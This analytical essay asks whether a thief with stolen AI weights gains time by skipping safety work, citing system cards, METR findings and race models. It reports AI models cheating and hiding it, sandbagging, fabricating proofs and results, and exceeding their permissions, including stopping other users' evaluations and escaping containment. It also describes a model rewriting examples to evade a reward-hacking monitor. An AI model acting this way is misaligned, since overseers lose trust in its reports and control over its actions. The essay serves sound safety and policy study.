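The news site Forkast reports that Sol often played down its cheating or left it out of its summaries, even though it called the same methods cheating in its private reasoning. A thief who reads that reasoning would therefore catch more of the cheating than one who reads only the summaries.

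A model like Sol could still be useful for research despite these results. METR's tasks contain hidden tests and answers that a model can find and use to cheat, and many research problems have neither. METR also thinks the wording of the prompts and tasks affects how often models cheat. OpenAI published its system card for Sol, its new flagship, two weeks after METR's report, so it evidently thought the model worth using.

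But Sol had been through OpenAI's alignment training, so its results show how a model behaves when that training is imperfect. A successor trained without it could cheat more.

### From Sol to Astra

OpenAI later measured how much better its next flagship, Astra, stayed within its task. It took the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test its agents were running when they broke into Hugging Face, and placed them in a simulated environment with tempting targets that were off limits. Sol, without the safeguards used in its public version, went after those targets instead of solving the assigned problem in 56% of tests. Astra didn't go after them in any test, and still solved some of the problems legitimately.

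OpenAI's launch post for Astra gives a slightly different figure, saying that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time in a test informed by the same incident, compared with 0% for Astra. The company may have rerun the test or changed how it counted.

Both figures are above the 37% that would cancel a four-week saving. If about half of a thief's agents attacked the wrong target, the thief would have to throw away half of its results. But OpenAI chose these problems because they were extremely difficult, and models are most likely to cheat when they can't find an honest solution.

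The difference was smaller in ordinary work. OpenAI found that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol's rates of going beyond what the user wanted as low, so such a reduction would save a research project little time.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of alignment training, because Astra is more capable than Sol and differs from it in other ways. OpenAI built the test around an incident it was trying to keep from happening again. It warns in the system card that the lack of observed failures does not show that Astra is reliable in other settings, and that the model may detect when it is being tested. Even without these problems, zero attempts in, say, 100 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to 3%.

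The step before Astra, from GPT-5.5 to Sol, may be more relevant to a thief. Sol went beyond the user's intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, even though OpenAI had done alignment work on both, so a more capable successor can behave worse. A thief who built on Astra would start with its good behavior, but couldn't count on that behavior lasting through months of further training to make the model more capable.

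### What early versions of Mythos Preview did

Anthropic's record is closer to a before-and-after comparison, because it covers versions of Claude Mythos Preview from before and after the company adjusted the training. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with the earlier versions.

Some of these incidents directly wasted research time. When a researcher asked the model to stop one evaluation that no longer produced useful results, it stopped all similar evaluations run by all users, despite specific warnings to be careful. When asked to look for security flaws in software, early versions occasionally inserted flaws and presented them as discoveries. In the 24-hour review, the model had made up steps and knowingly submitted incorrect proofs for hard mathematical problems.

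Anthropic published rates for several kinds of misbehaviour. A completion is one model output, and an episode is one attempt at a training task.

| Behaviour | Rate | Where Anthropic measured it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trying to get around a restriction | Under 0.01% of completions | Internal use |
| Starting a helper agent with looser permissions than the user probably intended | Under 0.01% of completions | Internal use |
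| Clear dishonesty | Under 0.0002% of completions | Internal use, earlier versions only |
| Putting confidential material where outsiders could reach it | Under 0.0002% of completions | Internal use |
| Gaining more access than the task allowed | About 0.2% of episodes | Training |
| Trying to get past network restrictions | About 0.05% of episodes, a fifth of them successful | Training |
| Destructive action under pressure | 0.3% of runs | A test designed to provoke it, final version |

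A rate per completion understates the problem in long tasks. If a task takes 1,000 completions and each has a 0.01% chance of an attempt to get around a restriction, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10%. This is an upper limit that assumes the attempts are independent. Most attempts would do little damage, since Anthropic found they were often ineffective and never subtle.

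Anthropic responded by adding several training environments that tempt the model to misbehave and penalise it when it does. Anthropic says they cover four habits: taking permissions the model was not given, destructive clean-up, destructive workarounds, and doing much more than the user asked. Some begin after the misbehaviour has happened, which teaches the model to admit it and avoid making things worse. The environments don't reward the model for finishing the task, because that could have taught it to misbehave covertly.

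The final version behaved better. Anthropic saw no clear cover-ups by it, though it still took reckless shortcuts when less was at stake. An outside tester placed the model in the middle of research that an AI agent had already begun to sabotage. One early checkpoint continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

None of this stopped Anthropic's researchers from using the model. A thief would therefore gain almost no time by skipping these environments, and would get an assistant that deletes colleagues' experiments more often.

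### Research lost to unreliable results

Comparing the incident rates above with a saving in days would require knowing how many hours of research the incidents destroyed. The system cards describe cases but do not total those hours, so the cases can only show how the losses arise.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked Mythos Preview to make a program run faster. After finishing the optimisation, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. It recorded 7.473 microseconds as its new best, although it had noted a stable median of about 7.58. Anyone who trusted the record would have thought the program was about 1.4% faster than it was. The extra runs also used up computing time.

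Two other cases came from Anthropic's tests of AI research ability. Mythos Preview was asked to speed up the training of a language model, and it moved the computation to a part of the program that was not timed. When it was asked to build a forecasting model, it found the data meant for grading that model and trained the model on them. Anthropic's checks caught both cases, and the company excluded the runs. A thief without such checks might have adopted a training method that saved no time and a forecasting model whose score was meaningless.

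In a simpler error, Mythos Preview once reported that a training run was complete because it had mistaken the target for the progress so far. According to Forkast's account of the GPT-5.6 system card, Sol changed a research draft to state that it had computed and verified an equation when it had not. The same card describes cases of "fabricating research results", according to the trade magazine R&D World. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers Sol's lying and disregard of user restrictions serious enough to worry people who just want to get work done.

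Yet researchers gained far more from these models than they lost. In a survey, Anthropic's technical staff estimated that they were, on average, about four times as productive with Mythos Preview as they would be without AI. The company estimates that this less than doubles its overall rate of progress, partly because researchers still need computing power to test their ideas. The staff may also have overestimated their productivity. When Anthropic followed up early claims that the model had made major research contributions by itself, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind.

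Many of Mythos Preview's failures also have little to do with alignment. Outside testers gave it an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key insights. It missed the fifth partly because it ran short of time, but also because it judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. Several people at Anthropic had worked full-time on such weaknesses for months without solving them. A thief who did all of the alignment work would still have much of this problem.

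Deliberate underperformance would be harder to notice than a false report. In one transcript from a test of AI research ability, Mythos Preview obtained several solutions unfairly and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that it would probably not catch Astra if the model covertly held back. Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was sabotaging safety tasks it did not like.

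Williams's worry is not based on measurement, and it concerns tasks a thief would rarely set. But a thief might have a related problem. A developer trains its model to act only with proper authorisation, so a model that detected it was working for a thief might refuse or do the work badly. The thief could try to train this out, but would then have to check that the model was performing as well as it could. This is speculation, but the developer's alignment work could slow the thief down in this way.

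### What a thief would keep and what it would drop

The objection holds only if a thief must do all of the safety work or none of it, and a thief interested only in speed would keep whatever made its research faster. It would want a model that follows instructions and reports honestly, for the same reasons a company does. It would also keep some of the testing, because a developer can't decide what to train next without knowing whether its new model is better.

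A thief could also make the model somewhat more reliable by spending a few minutes writing instructions for it. In tests with impossible computer tasks, Mythos Preview cheated or overreached less often when Anthropic gave it written instructions not to.

The work then falls into three groups. The last column uses the estimates from the earlier sections.

| Safety work | A self-interested thief would | Time saved by skipping it |
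| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing loopholes in training tasks | Keep it | None, once bad results are counted |
| Training the model to follow instructions, report honestly and leave other people's work alone | Keep it | None, once bad results are counted |
| Testing abilities and reading transcripts for cheating | Keep it | None, once bad results are counted |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests, and protections for teenagers | Drop it at no cost | Little |
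| Searching for jailbreaks, filtering answers, staged release | Drop it at no cost | Close to none, apart from staff and chips |
| Monitoring training runs and agents at work | Drop it at a later risk | About 4 to 14 days per generation |
| Waiting before internal use | Drop it at a later risk | Up to 7 days under Anthropic's 14-day rule |
| Isolating training runs, and pausing them after incidents | Drop it at a later risk | Up to 12 to 25 days in a period like July to October 2026 |
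| Testing for hidden goals and deliberate underperformance | Drop it at a later risk | Close to none if the tests run beside other work |

The safety work a thief could skip without any downside mostly guards against misuse and hardly delays the next model. One example is the training that raised the refusal rate for disguised hacking requests from 59% for OpenAI's Sol to 91.5% for its Astra. Nearly all the days a thief could save come from work in the last group, where the risk of skipping it appears later.

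The groups are not sharply separated. Anthropic lists "emergent misalignment" as one possible source of trouble, in which training that rewards a minor fault leads the model to develop different and possibly more dangerous faults elsewhere. A thief who left a few harmless-looking loopholes open to save time could therefore get a model that misbehaves in other kinds of work. Anthropic's own checks missed some faulty training tasks, and the company thinks errors in its tasks may have contributed to Mythos Preview's recklessness.

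A thief in a hurry might also penalise the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. OpenAI avoids doing this because the model might learn to hide its cheating. Anthropic tested its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, and the monitor raised a serious alarm for about 90% of them. Anthropic then had Mythos Preview rewrite examples that the monitor had reliably caught. After a single rewrite, all of them still raised the alarm. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and try up to 50 times, about 40% no longer did. Anthropic considers this second test unrealistically hard for its own system because it does not train against the monitor. A thief who trained against the monitor would create similar conditions.

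METR has a similar concern about careful developers. It was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse tendencies. If future models misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. A thief who dropped the tests for hidden goals could not tell an honest model from one that had learned to hide its cheating.

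Suppose a thief discovers late in a generation that its agents have been falsifying results, and has to repeat 60 days of work. Monitoring that takes 4 days per generation would save time on average if it prevented such a loss in more than 7% of generations. If the monitoring took 14 days, it would have to prevent the loss in more than 23% of generations.

OpenAI stopped training twice in 2026 because its agents had broken out of their test environments, so serious misbehaviour is common enough to matter at these thresholds. But a thief that ignored the breakouts might have lost much less than 60 days of research. On this evidence, a thief that kept the first group of work and dropped the rest would probably gain time in most generations, but in an occasional one it would lose more time than it had saved.

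## Calculations of the edge when AI systems do the research

The estimates so far assume that AI at most doubles the speed of research. If AI systems came to do most of the research, a model generation could shrink from months to weeks. Any safety delay that did not shrink with it would take up a larger share of each generation, so a thief would gain more by skipping it. The calculations below only illustrate how large this effect could be. They use round numbers and assume the same research multiplier for the thief and the victim, which is generous to a thief with fewer chips.

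### A fixed delay in a shorter generation

Let a model generation need *G* days of work at the pace of human researchers alone, and let *m* be the research multiplier. The work then takes *G*/*m* days. If safety work holds the developer up for another *d* days, which the thief avoids, the developer needs *G*/*m* + *d* days and the thief needs *G*/*m*. The thief's edge is the first figure divided by the second:

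(*G*/*m* + *d*) ÷ (*G*/*m*) = 1 + *dm*/*G*

An edge of 1.5 means that the thief finishes three generations while the developer finishes two. The table uses *G* = 120 and *d* = 7. The value of *d* is the seven days Anthropic would lose to its 14-day wait if each new model doubled the pace of research.

| Research multiplier | Developer's days | Thief's days | Thief's edge | Research speed at which the thief still keeps pace |
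| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 127 | 120 | 1.06 | 94% of the victim's |
| 2 | 67 | 60 | 1.12 | 90% |
| 10 | 19 | 12 | 1.58 | 63% |
| 30 | 11 | 4 | 2.75 | 36% |

The thief saves seven days per generation in every row, but saves them more often at a higher multiplier. At a multiplier of ten, the thief finishes ten generations in 120 days, while the developer finishes just over six.

The last column is for a thief that does research more slowly than its victim, for example because it has fewer chips. At a multiplier of 30, the thief could work at 36% of the victim's speed and still finish each generation at the same time. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, the thief would need about 13% of the victim's chips to do this. A thief with a sixteenth of the chips, the higher estimate of China's disadvantage, would work at a quarter of the speed and keep pace only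 once the multiplier reached about 51.

The same arithmetic shows how much work a thief with unreliable models could repeat before losing the seven days it saved. At a multiplier of one, repeating 6% of the work would cancel the gain. At ten, the figure is 58%, and at 30 the thief could do everything twice and still be ahead. The share rises because faster agents redo spoiled work sooner, while the avoided delay is still seven days. This weakens the objection that careless thieves waste their gains, at least for mistakes that more work can repair. Repeating the work would not help a thief whose agents had exposed the theft or escaped its control.

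The result depends heavily on *G*. If a generation takes 150 days today and AI already doubles the pace of research, the same generation would take 300 days at human pace, and the edge at a multiplier of ten would be 1.23 instead of 1.58.

### Assumptions that keep the edge small

If safety work speeds up as much as other research, the seven days become 7/*m* days, and the edge stays at 1.06 however large the multiplier *m* gets.

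The edge also stays small if part of the generation cannot be shortened. Suppose 60 of the 120 days are training runs of fixed length. At a multiplier of ten, the other 60 days of work shrink to six, so the thief needs 66 days and the developer 73, an edge of about 1.11. At a multiplier of 30, the edge is still about 1.11, and it can never exceed 1.12.

In that case, though, the whole generation never gets twice as fast, because the training runs alone take 60 days. To speed it up tenfold, developers would need to shorten the runs with more chips or more efficient training methods, or find improvements that don't need a long run. The large edges in the table assume that they do this.

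*G* may also grow, because later generations may need more research once the easy ideas have been used. If the research needed and the multiplier both grew tenfold, a generation would still take 120 days and the edge would still be 1.06.

A higher multiplier would affect the kinds of delay found so far in different ways. Monitoring takes a share of the chips, so a thief who switched it off would gain the same percentage in speed (at most 20%) however long a generation lasted.

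A wait set by a rule is the closest match to a fixed delay. Suppose each new model doubles the pace of research and the newest gives a multiplier of ten. During a 14-day wait, the developer's researchers continue with the previous model at a multiplier of five and do 70 of the 120 days' work. They do the other 50 in five days with the new model and finish after 19 days, as in the table. If the newest model gave a multiplier of 30, they would finish the whole generation with the previous model in eight days, before the wait ended, so the edge in that generation would be 2, not 2.75. The edge could grow again over several generations, because the developer would be working with models two or three versions old.

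Developers would lose the most time to long stoppages. If AI systems made research ten times faster, OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have delayed 110 days' worth of work at human pace, nearly a whole model generation.

### Where the multiplier stands

In September 2026, Anthropic reported finding no sustained doubling of its pace. Two months later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the company close to a sustained doubling. METR had spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff.

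METR's main figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributed most of it to AI.

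The research multiplier could be somewhat higher or lower than 1.9. METR compared Anthropic's pace with the company's earlier pace, when its researchers already had some help from AI. If that help had made research 1.2 times as fast, and AI caused all of the later acceleration, the multiplier would now be about 2.3. If the earlier help had made no difference, and AI caused only half of the acceleration, it would be about 1.5. For multipliers in this range, with *G* = 120 and *d* = 7, a thief's edge today would be between 1.09 and 1.13.

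*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani, lists caveats from METR that give reason to doubt even this range. The acceleration may apply only to well-specified tasks, which software or a language model can grade, not to messier work. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent gain look bigger. METR's staff disagreed somewhat among themselves, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

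Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. In the same statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended the redactions partly on the grounds that the details could give others a roadmap for going faster. A thief who took internal documents along with the weights might get that roadmap.

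Anthropic's staff reported much larger gains than METR measured. In informal polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The staff's figure and METR's are compatible if AI doesn't speed up a large part of the work. If 48% of a generation's time stayed fixed and the rest went 12 times as fast, research as a whole would go 1.9 times as fast.

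That is close to the example with 60 days of fixed training runs, in which the edge never exceeds 1.12. The match could easily be a coincidence, because self-reports may be too high and the 12 refers to the newest model while the 1.9 covers a whole year. The Indian Express also quotes METR as seeing no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress. The choice between these assumptions hardly matters at the current low multiplier, but it would matter a great deal at a multiplier of ten.

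### Why safety work might stay slow

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) suggests that safety work might speed up less than other research. One of the two main reasons it gives is that safety is harder to measure. A researcher, human or automated, can see from a test score whether a model has become better at programming. But if a model hides its misbehaviour, a better safety score may mean only that it has become better at hiding it.

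The second reason is that automated researchers produce more experiments, code and decisions per week, and someone has to check them. Chan and colleagues use "oversight gap" to mean the difference between the oversight a project needs and the oversight it gets. They expect this gap to widen for several other reasons too. People who no longer write the code may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors, and each decision may matter more if the next model is a bigger step than today's.

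The fixed delay in the table is a fairly mild version of this problem. Suppose reviewers need seven days to check one generation's output. If faster research only delivers the same output sooner, the delay *d* stays at seven days. But if cheap AI labour also doubles the number of experiments per generation, the same reviewers need 14 days, and the edge at a multiplier of ten rises from 1.58 to 2.17. The developer could hire more reviewers or check only a sample of the output, but reviewers would miss more problems with a smaller sample.

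Chan and colleagues also say that automation could help by freeing researchers to spend more time on oversight. They add that AI agents leave extensive logs and that a developer can watch them continuously, which human staff would not accept. There is little data on which effect is stronger. They point out that nobody knows whether AI raises the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams, and they recommend that companies start measuring this.

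How often a project has to stop for review also depends on what triggers the review. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) imagines a US government project to build AI that matches people in all cognitive areas. She recommends that oversight requirements increase with how much AI speeds up the project, and that a board with legal authority approve decisions such as training a new model. Technical teams would report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. At the time, OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase.

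Tests triggered by progress recur in every generation, however short, so they behave like the fixed delay in the table. A quarterly review would barely delay a fast developer, but if a generation took four days, more than 20 generations would pass between reviews.

Institutions can sometimes speed up without AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a US alert system, introduced in 1959, that in its first year cut the time for urgent intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. But that system sped up delivery, whereas a board reviewing a new model would spend most of its time understanding the evidence.

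### What automated safety research has done

The best evidence that safety work can speed up comes from an August 2026 experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave AI agents ten known faults to fix, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking. The three researchers did the work in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, which had asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) whether alignment could keep up as models help to develop their successors.

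For each fault, the experiment worked as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research.
2. Five further agents, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, each proposed a training method and described it in a short paper before seeing any result.
3. A monitor, also running on Opus 4.8, checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test questions.
4. The agent trained a small open model of two to seven billion parameters for about 30 minutes on one chip.
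5. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and tried again for up to 48 hours.

Each method's score was the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model's result and a perfect one. A method that raised a model's honesty score from 40% to 70%, for example, closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five such tests with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if the model fails to improve on any one of them. They also kept one test hidden from the agents and rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

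The agents improved the hidden test score for all ten faults, and their methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers had up to eight hours each to propose a method for one of seven faults. The agents overtook the best human proposal after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

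The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction, so a lack of human guidance would not slow them down on faults of this kind.

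A smaller test is more relevant to a frontier developer. Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, worked on an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 sets of training data and brought the checkpoint to an alignment score of 65%. The released model, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

Automated alignment research of this sort costs very little. Chen and colleagues give a cost of $4 per hour for one agent, so five agents working for 48 hours cost $960, plus the cost of chips for training. A thief with a capable stolen model could afford that too. If automated alignment works well, thieves have little reason to skip it, and the developer loses little time by doing it.

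The experiment also shows that AI agents can quickly produce more work than people can review. The agents proposed 1,601 methods, and a person spending half an hour on each description would need about 20 working weeks to read them all. Chen and colleagues left most of the checking to AI monitors, which flagged 39 methods as cheating. Most of these reran the same model repeatedly to get a lucky score, and none of the 39 became a reported result. But the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and monitors that run on the same model as the agents may share their blind spots.

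Damage to other abilities would also limit how much time a developer would save. The small models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them, but the ability check was too coarse to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. A developer would have to repair such losses or accept a worse model.

The more serious limit is that the agents can only work on faults that someone has already noticed and can score in minutes. Some faults may appear only after a model has worked by itself for days. If a fault appears on the third day of a session, two rounds of testing and repair take at least six days. Chen and colleagues warn that, for this reason, alignment may improve more slowly than capability. They also did not test whether the repairs survive the extensive further reinforcement learning that a frontier model would go through.

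OpenAI has had some success with automating security. In August, it wrote that it expected models to drive most security work soon, so that safeguards could grow with capability. When its agents attacked the company's containment during the September pause, they moved between systems and reached the internet, according to The Tribune. OpenAI now runs such attacks continuously with its strongest models, so it can find many weaknesses without stopping training.

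Flaws have to be repaired as well as found, and repairs can be slow for reasons that have little to do with research. The Straits Times reports that the developers of Brotli, the compression tool in which the agents found a flaw, had corrected the underlying error in February but had not published a new version at the time because nobody knew the error was a security risk.

A mixture of fast and slow safety work therefore seems more likely than either extreme. Fixing known faults and attacking the containment should speed up with the multiplier. Human review, mandatory waiting periods and tests that need days of observation should speed up much less. If five of the seven days shrank with the multiplier and two did not, the edge would be 1.21 at a multiplier of ten and 1.54 at 30. The split is a guess, but even two days of fixed delay would matter once research was fast enough. A developer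 could gain more by shortening its slowest review than by automating more of the work that is already fast.

### Formal race models

Economists have built models of AI races in which safety work slows developers down. The three models below assume this trade-off between safety and speed but don't measure it, so they can't supply the missing numbers.

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents the best-known model. In it, teams decide how much to invest in safety, and competition pushes them to give up safety for speed. The model does not include calendar time, so it cannot be used to estimate how many days a given precaution adds.

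Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, includes time explicitly. Two players race to deploy AI that can do everything the human mind can. The probability that the system is safe depends on the time *τ* spent on safety research before deployment:

*π* = 1 − e^(−*λτ*)

Here *λ* is the rate at which safety research makes progress. With no research the system is certain to fail, and each further day of research helps less than the one before. A seven-day delay raises the probability of a safe system from zero to 50% if *λ* is 0.1 per day, but only to 0.7% if *λ* is 0.001 per day. Tan treats *λ* as constant, but if automated safety research kept up with the multiplier, *λ* would rise and a few days would improve safety much more.

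Tan's main result is that when the winner takes everything, the damage from an unsafe system does not deter a player from rushing, because it hits both players equally. Let *V* be the value of a safe system, *I* the cost of deploying it, *D* the damage from an unsafe one and *π* the probability that the system is safe. The player who deploys first expects *πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*, and the other expects −(1 − *π*)*D*. The damage term cancels when the two are compared, so a player prefers to deploy first whenever *V* is greater than *I*/*π*, however large *D* is.

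With *I* = 1, *π* = 0.5 and *D* = 10, a player will race for any prize above 2, but deploying first has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 12. Tan calls the range from 2 to 12 the "suicide region". If *D* doubles to 20, the upper limit rises to 22 and the lower limit stays at 2. In this model, a worse disaster would not make a thief more careful. The result depends on the assumption that waiting does not make the rival safer, which may not hold if the two sides can make an agreement.

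The victim might also hurry. A developer that thinks its rival is less careful has a further reason to deploy first, worth *D* times the difference between their chances of producing a safe system. In the example with *D* = 10, a developer that put its own chance of success at 50% and the thief's at 40% would gain an extra 1 from going first. That would cover the whole cost of deployment, so it would deploy a system of almost any value. A victim that knew of the theft might therefore cut its own safety work, which would lower *d* and shrink the thief's edge.

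Tan's model also leaves no room for safety work that speeds up research, such as training a model to report honestly.

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, makes nearly the opposite assumption, that a product does less harm as its quality rises. Two companies choose when to release a product, and its quality *q* rises with development time. In Qi's worked example, harm is (1 − *q*)², so a product at half of full quality does a quarter of the maximum harm, and one at three quarters does a sixteenth. Companies in the model still release too early, because the first to release wins a larger share of the market.

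This describes faults that further development fixes, such as unreliable answers. It doesn't describe dangerous capabilities well, because a better model can also be better at hacking or, like GPT-5.6 Sol, more inclined to overstep its instructions. A thief without customers also gains nothing from being first to market.

Qi finds that mandatory waiting periods make models worse. If a company must wait a fixed time between declaring a model finished and releasing it, and may not improve the model during the wait, it declares the model finished earlier. The release date stays the same, at least for short waits, but the company has less time to improve the model. This result depends on the ban on improvements during the wait. Anthropic imposed no such ban before releasing Mythos Preview, and its 14-day rule doesn't include one. A rule that let developers keep improving a model's safety during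 the wait would avoid this problem, although a thief would still gain by skipping the wait.

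## Scenarios and expert estimates of how much time adequate safety work would take

The delays in the earlier sections come from the safety work that developers do now. Some researchers think developers will need months or years of extra safety work once AI systems do most AI research. If a developer did that extra work, a thief could skip much more.

### Plans lasting from two months to ten years

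Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, one of the two organisations that reviewed OpenAI's systems in October 2026. His *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five ways to deal with the danger that AI systems take over, ordered by how much political will each needs.

| Plan | Who makes time for safety | How much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Governments, under strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
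| B | The US government, by securing a lead for American developers | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, by spending its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company that is barely interested | Some compute, but no pause |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

He estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. Each period in the table is the lead time that goes with a certain level of political will, so the figures are closer to time budgets than to estimates of how long safety work takes.

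Greenblatt has since helped to work out Plan C in more detail, in a rough draft that assumes a lead of one to 12 months. The draft describes a takeover by misaligned AI as arguably the most likely outcome even if the company follows the plan, so he evidently doesn't think a few months are adequate. The company would go through four phases:

1. It prepares, until AI speeds up its research labour about threefold.
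2. It continues to train more capable models, monitors and restricts them so that even disloyal ones could do little harm, and gets as much safety research out of them as it can.
3. It stops increasing capability once the models could take over both AI research and safety research. It spends most of its lead on this pause.
4. It hands the work over to the models, leaving them part of the lead.

The pause comes late because more capable models get more safety research done per week. During the pause, researchers would first try to rule out scheming, in which a model only pretends to be loyal. One way is to study models deliberately made disloyal. The researchers would then build tests for work that is hard to check, such as judging a research plan, and train the models on some of them. They would hold other tests back to see whether the improvement carries over to unfamiliar work.

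A thief would gain far more time from a long pause than the one to four weeks per generation it might save today. Suppose the company pauses development and a thief steals its latest model, then works at half the company's normal speed because it has fewer chips. During a nine-month pause, the thief would make as much progress as the company normally makes in four and a half months. If the company then resumed its normal speed and the thief continued at half that speed, the company would need another nine months to catch up. But the thief would be relying on a model that the company did not yet trust to do research unsupervised.

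The models also need time after the handover to make their successors safe. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, Greenblatt guesses that if the handover went well, a lead of about a month would give the models a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, though he puts a question mark after the 90%. He thinks AI systems as capable as top human experts might run more than 30 times as fast as people. At 30 times human speed, they would do two and a half years' worth of thinking in a month.

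In the post, Greenblatt also considers a safety tax on research effort, which is the effort needed to keep successor models trustworthy divided by the effort needed to make them more capable. Greenblatt thinks this tax could be negligible or far above 100%, such as tenfold. With a 20% tax, a thief who skipped the safety work could put 1.2 times as much effort into capability as a careful developer of the same size. With a tenfold tax, the thief could put in 11 times as much.

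Greenblatt expects the safety tax to become small eventually, because cheap AI labour helps safety research more than it helps capability research, which needs more chips for experiments. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* gives reasons for expecting the opposite, such as that safety is hard to measure.

### A decade, or "an extra year or two"

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a scenario that resembles Plan A. In it, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at every kind of thinking, from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers think people can delay superintelligence until the world is ready for it, but can't prevent it.

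Kokotajlo thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. He also sees a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028. Even the slow path would transform the world, with economic output perhaps doubling every year. Semafor reports that the proposal has already drawn criticism from people who want AI to advance faster and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

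Plan A and *AI 2040* both give about ten years, but the second figure adds little support to the first, because Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others.

A ten-year agreement would also include China, so the likely thief would be a third country or a signatory that cheated. Counting from mid-2026, the delay would spread roughly four years of work over 14. A secret project with stolen weights could therefore reach superintelligence at the same time as everyone else by working at 29% of the pace developers would otherwise have kept. If speed grows with the square root of computing power, the project would need only about 8% of the chips required for the full pace. The agreement would depend on inspectors being able to find fairly small hidden data centres.

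Amodei asked for much less in September 2026, when he called for slowing frontier development to gain "an extra year or two". Two months later he proposed a legal minimum wait of 60 to 90 days per model. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, the waits would add up to one year after four to six generations. Amodei has a commercial interest in a slowdown that applies to every developer, because it would keep Anthropic near the front.

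No company has handed its research over to AI systems, so nobody has tested any of these estimates of how long it would take to make that safe. The closest evidence is the August 2026 experiment in which AI agents repaired known faults in small models within 48 hours. That is encouraging for visible faults, but Greenblatt's plan allots much of its time to faults that a model might be hiding.

### How much progress fits into a year

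The value of an extra year depends on how fast research is going. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how research would speed up after full automation. Its co-authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

Let *A* be the quality of AI software. Once AI systems do all the research, the calculation assumes that the amount of research labour grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to

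*A*^(*λ* − *β*),

where *λ* measures how much extra labour helps and *β* how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Averages from three fields of AI research are *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, which makes the exponent 0.39. Every doubling of *A* makes progress 2^0.39, or 1.31, times as fast, so the next doubling takes 76% as long.

If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress doubles after nine or ten months and reaches ten times today's pace after about 17 months. Progress that takes a year today would then take about five weeks.

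There are good reasons to doubt this acceleration. It requires *λ* to exceed *β*, and for two of the three fields the 90% range includes values at which progress would slow down instead. The calculation also leaves out chip shortages. Chan and colleagues point out that if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an explosion. Training runs that take three months or more could also delay each new generation.

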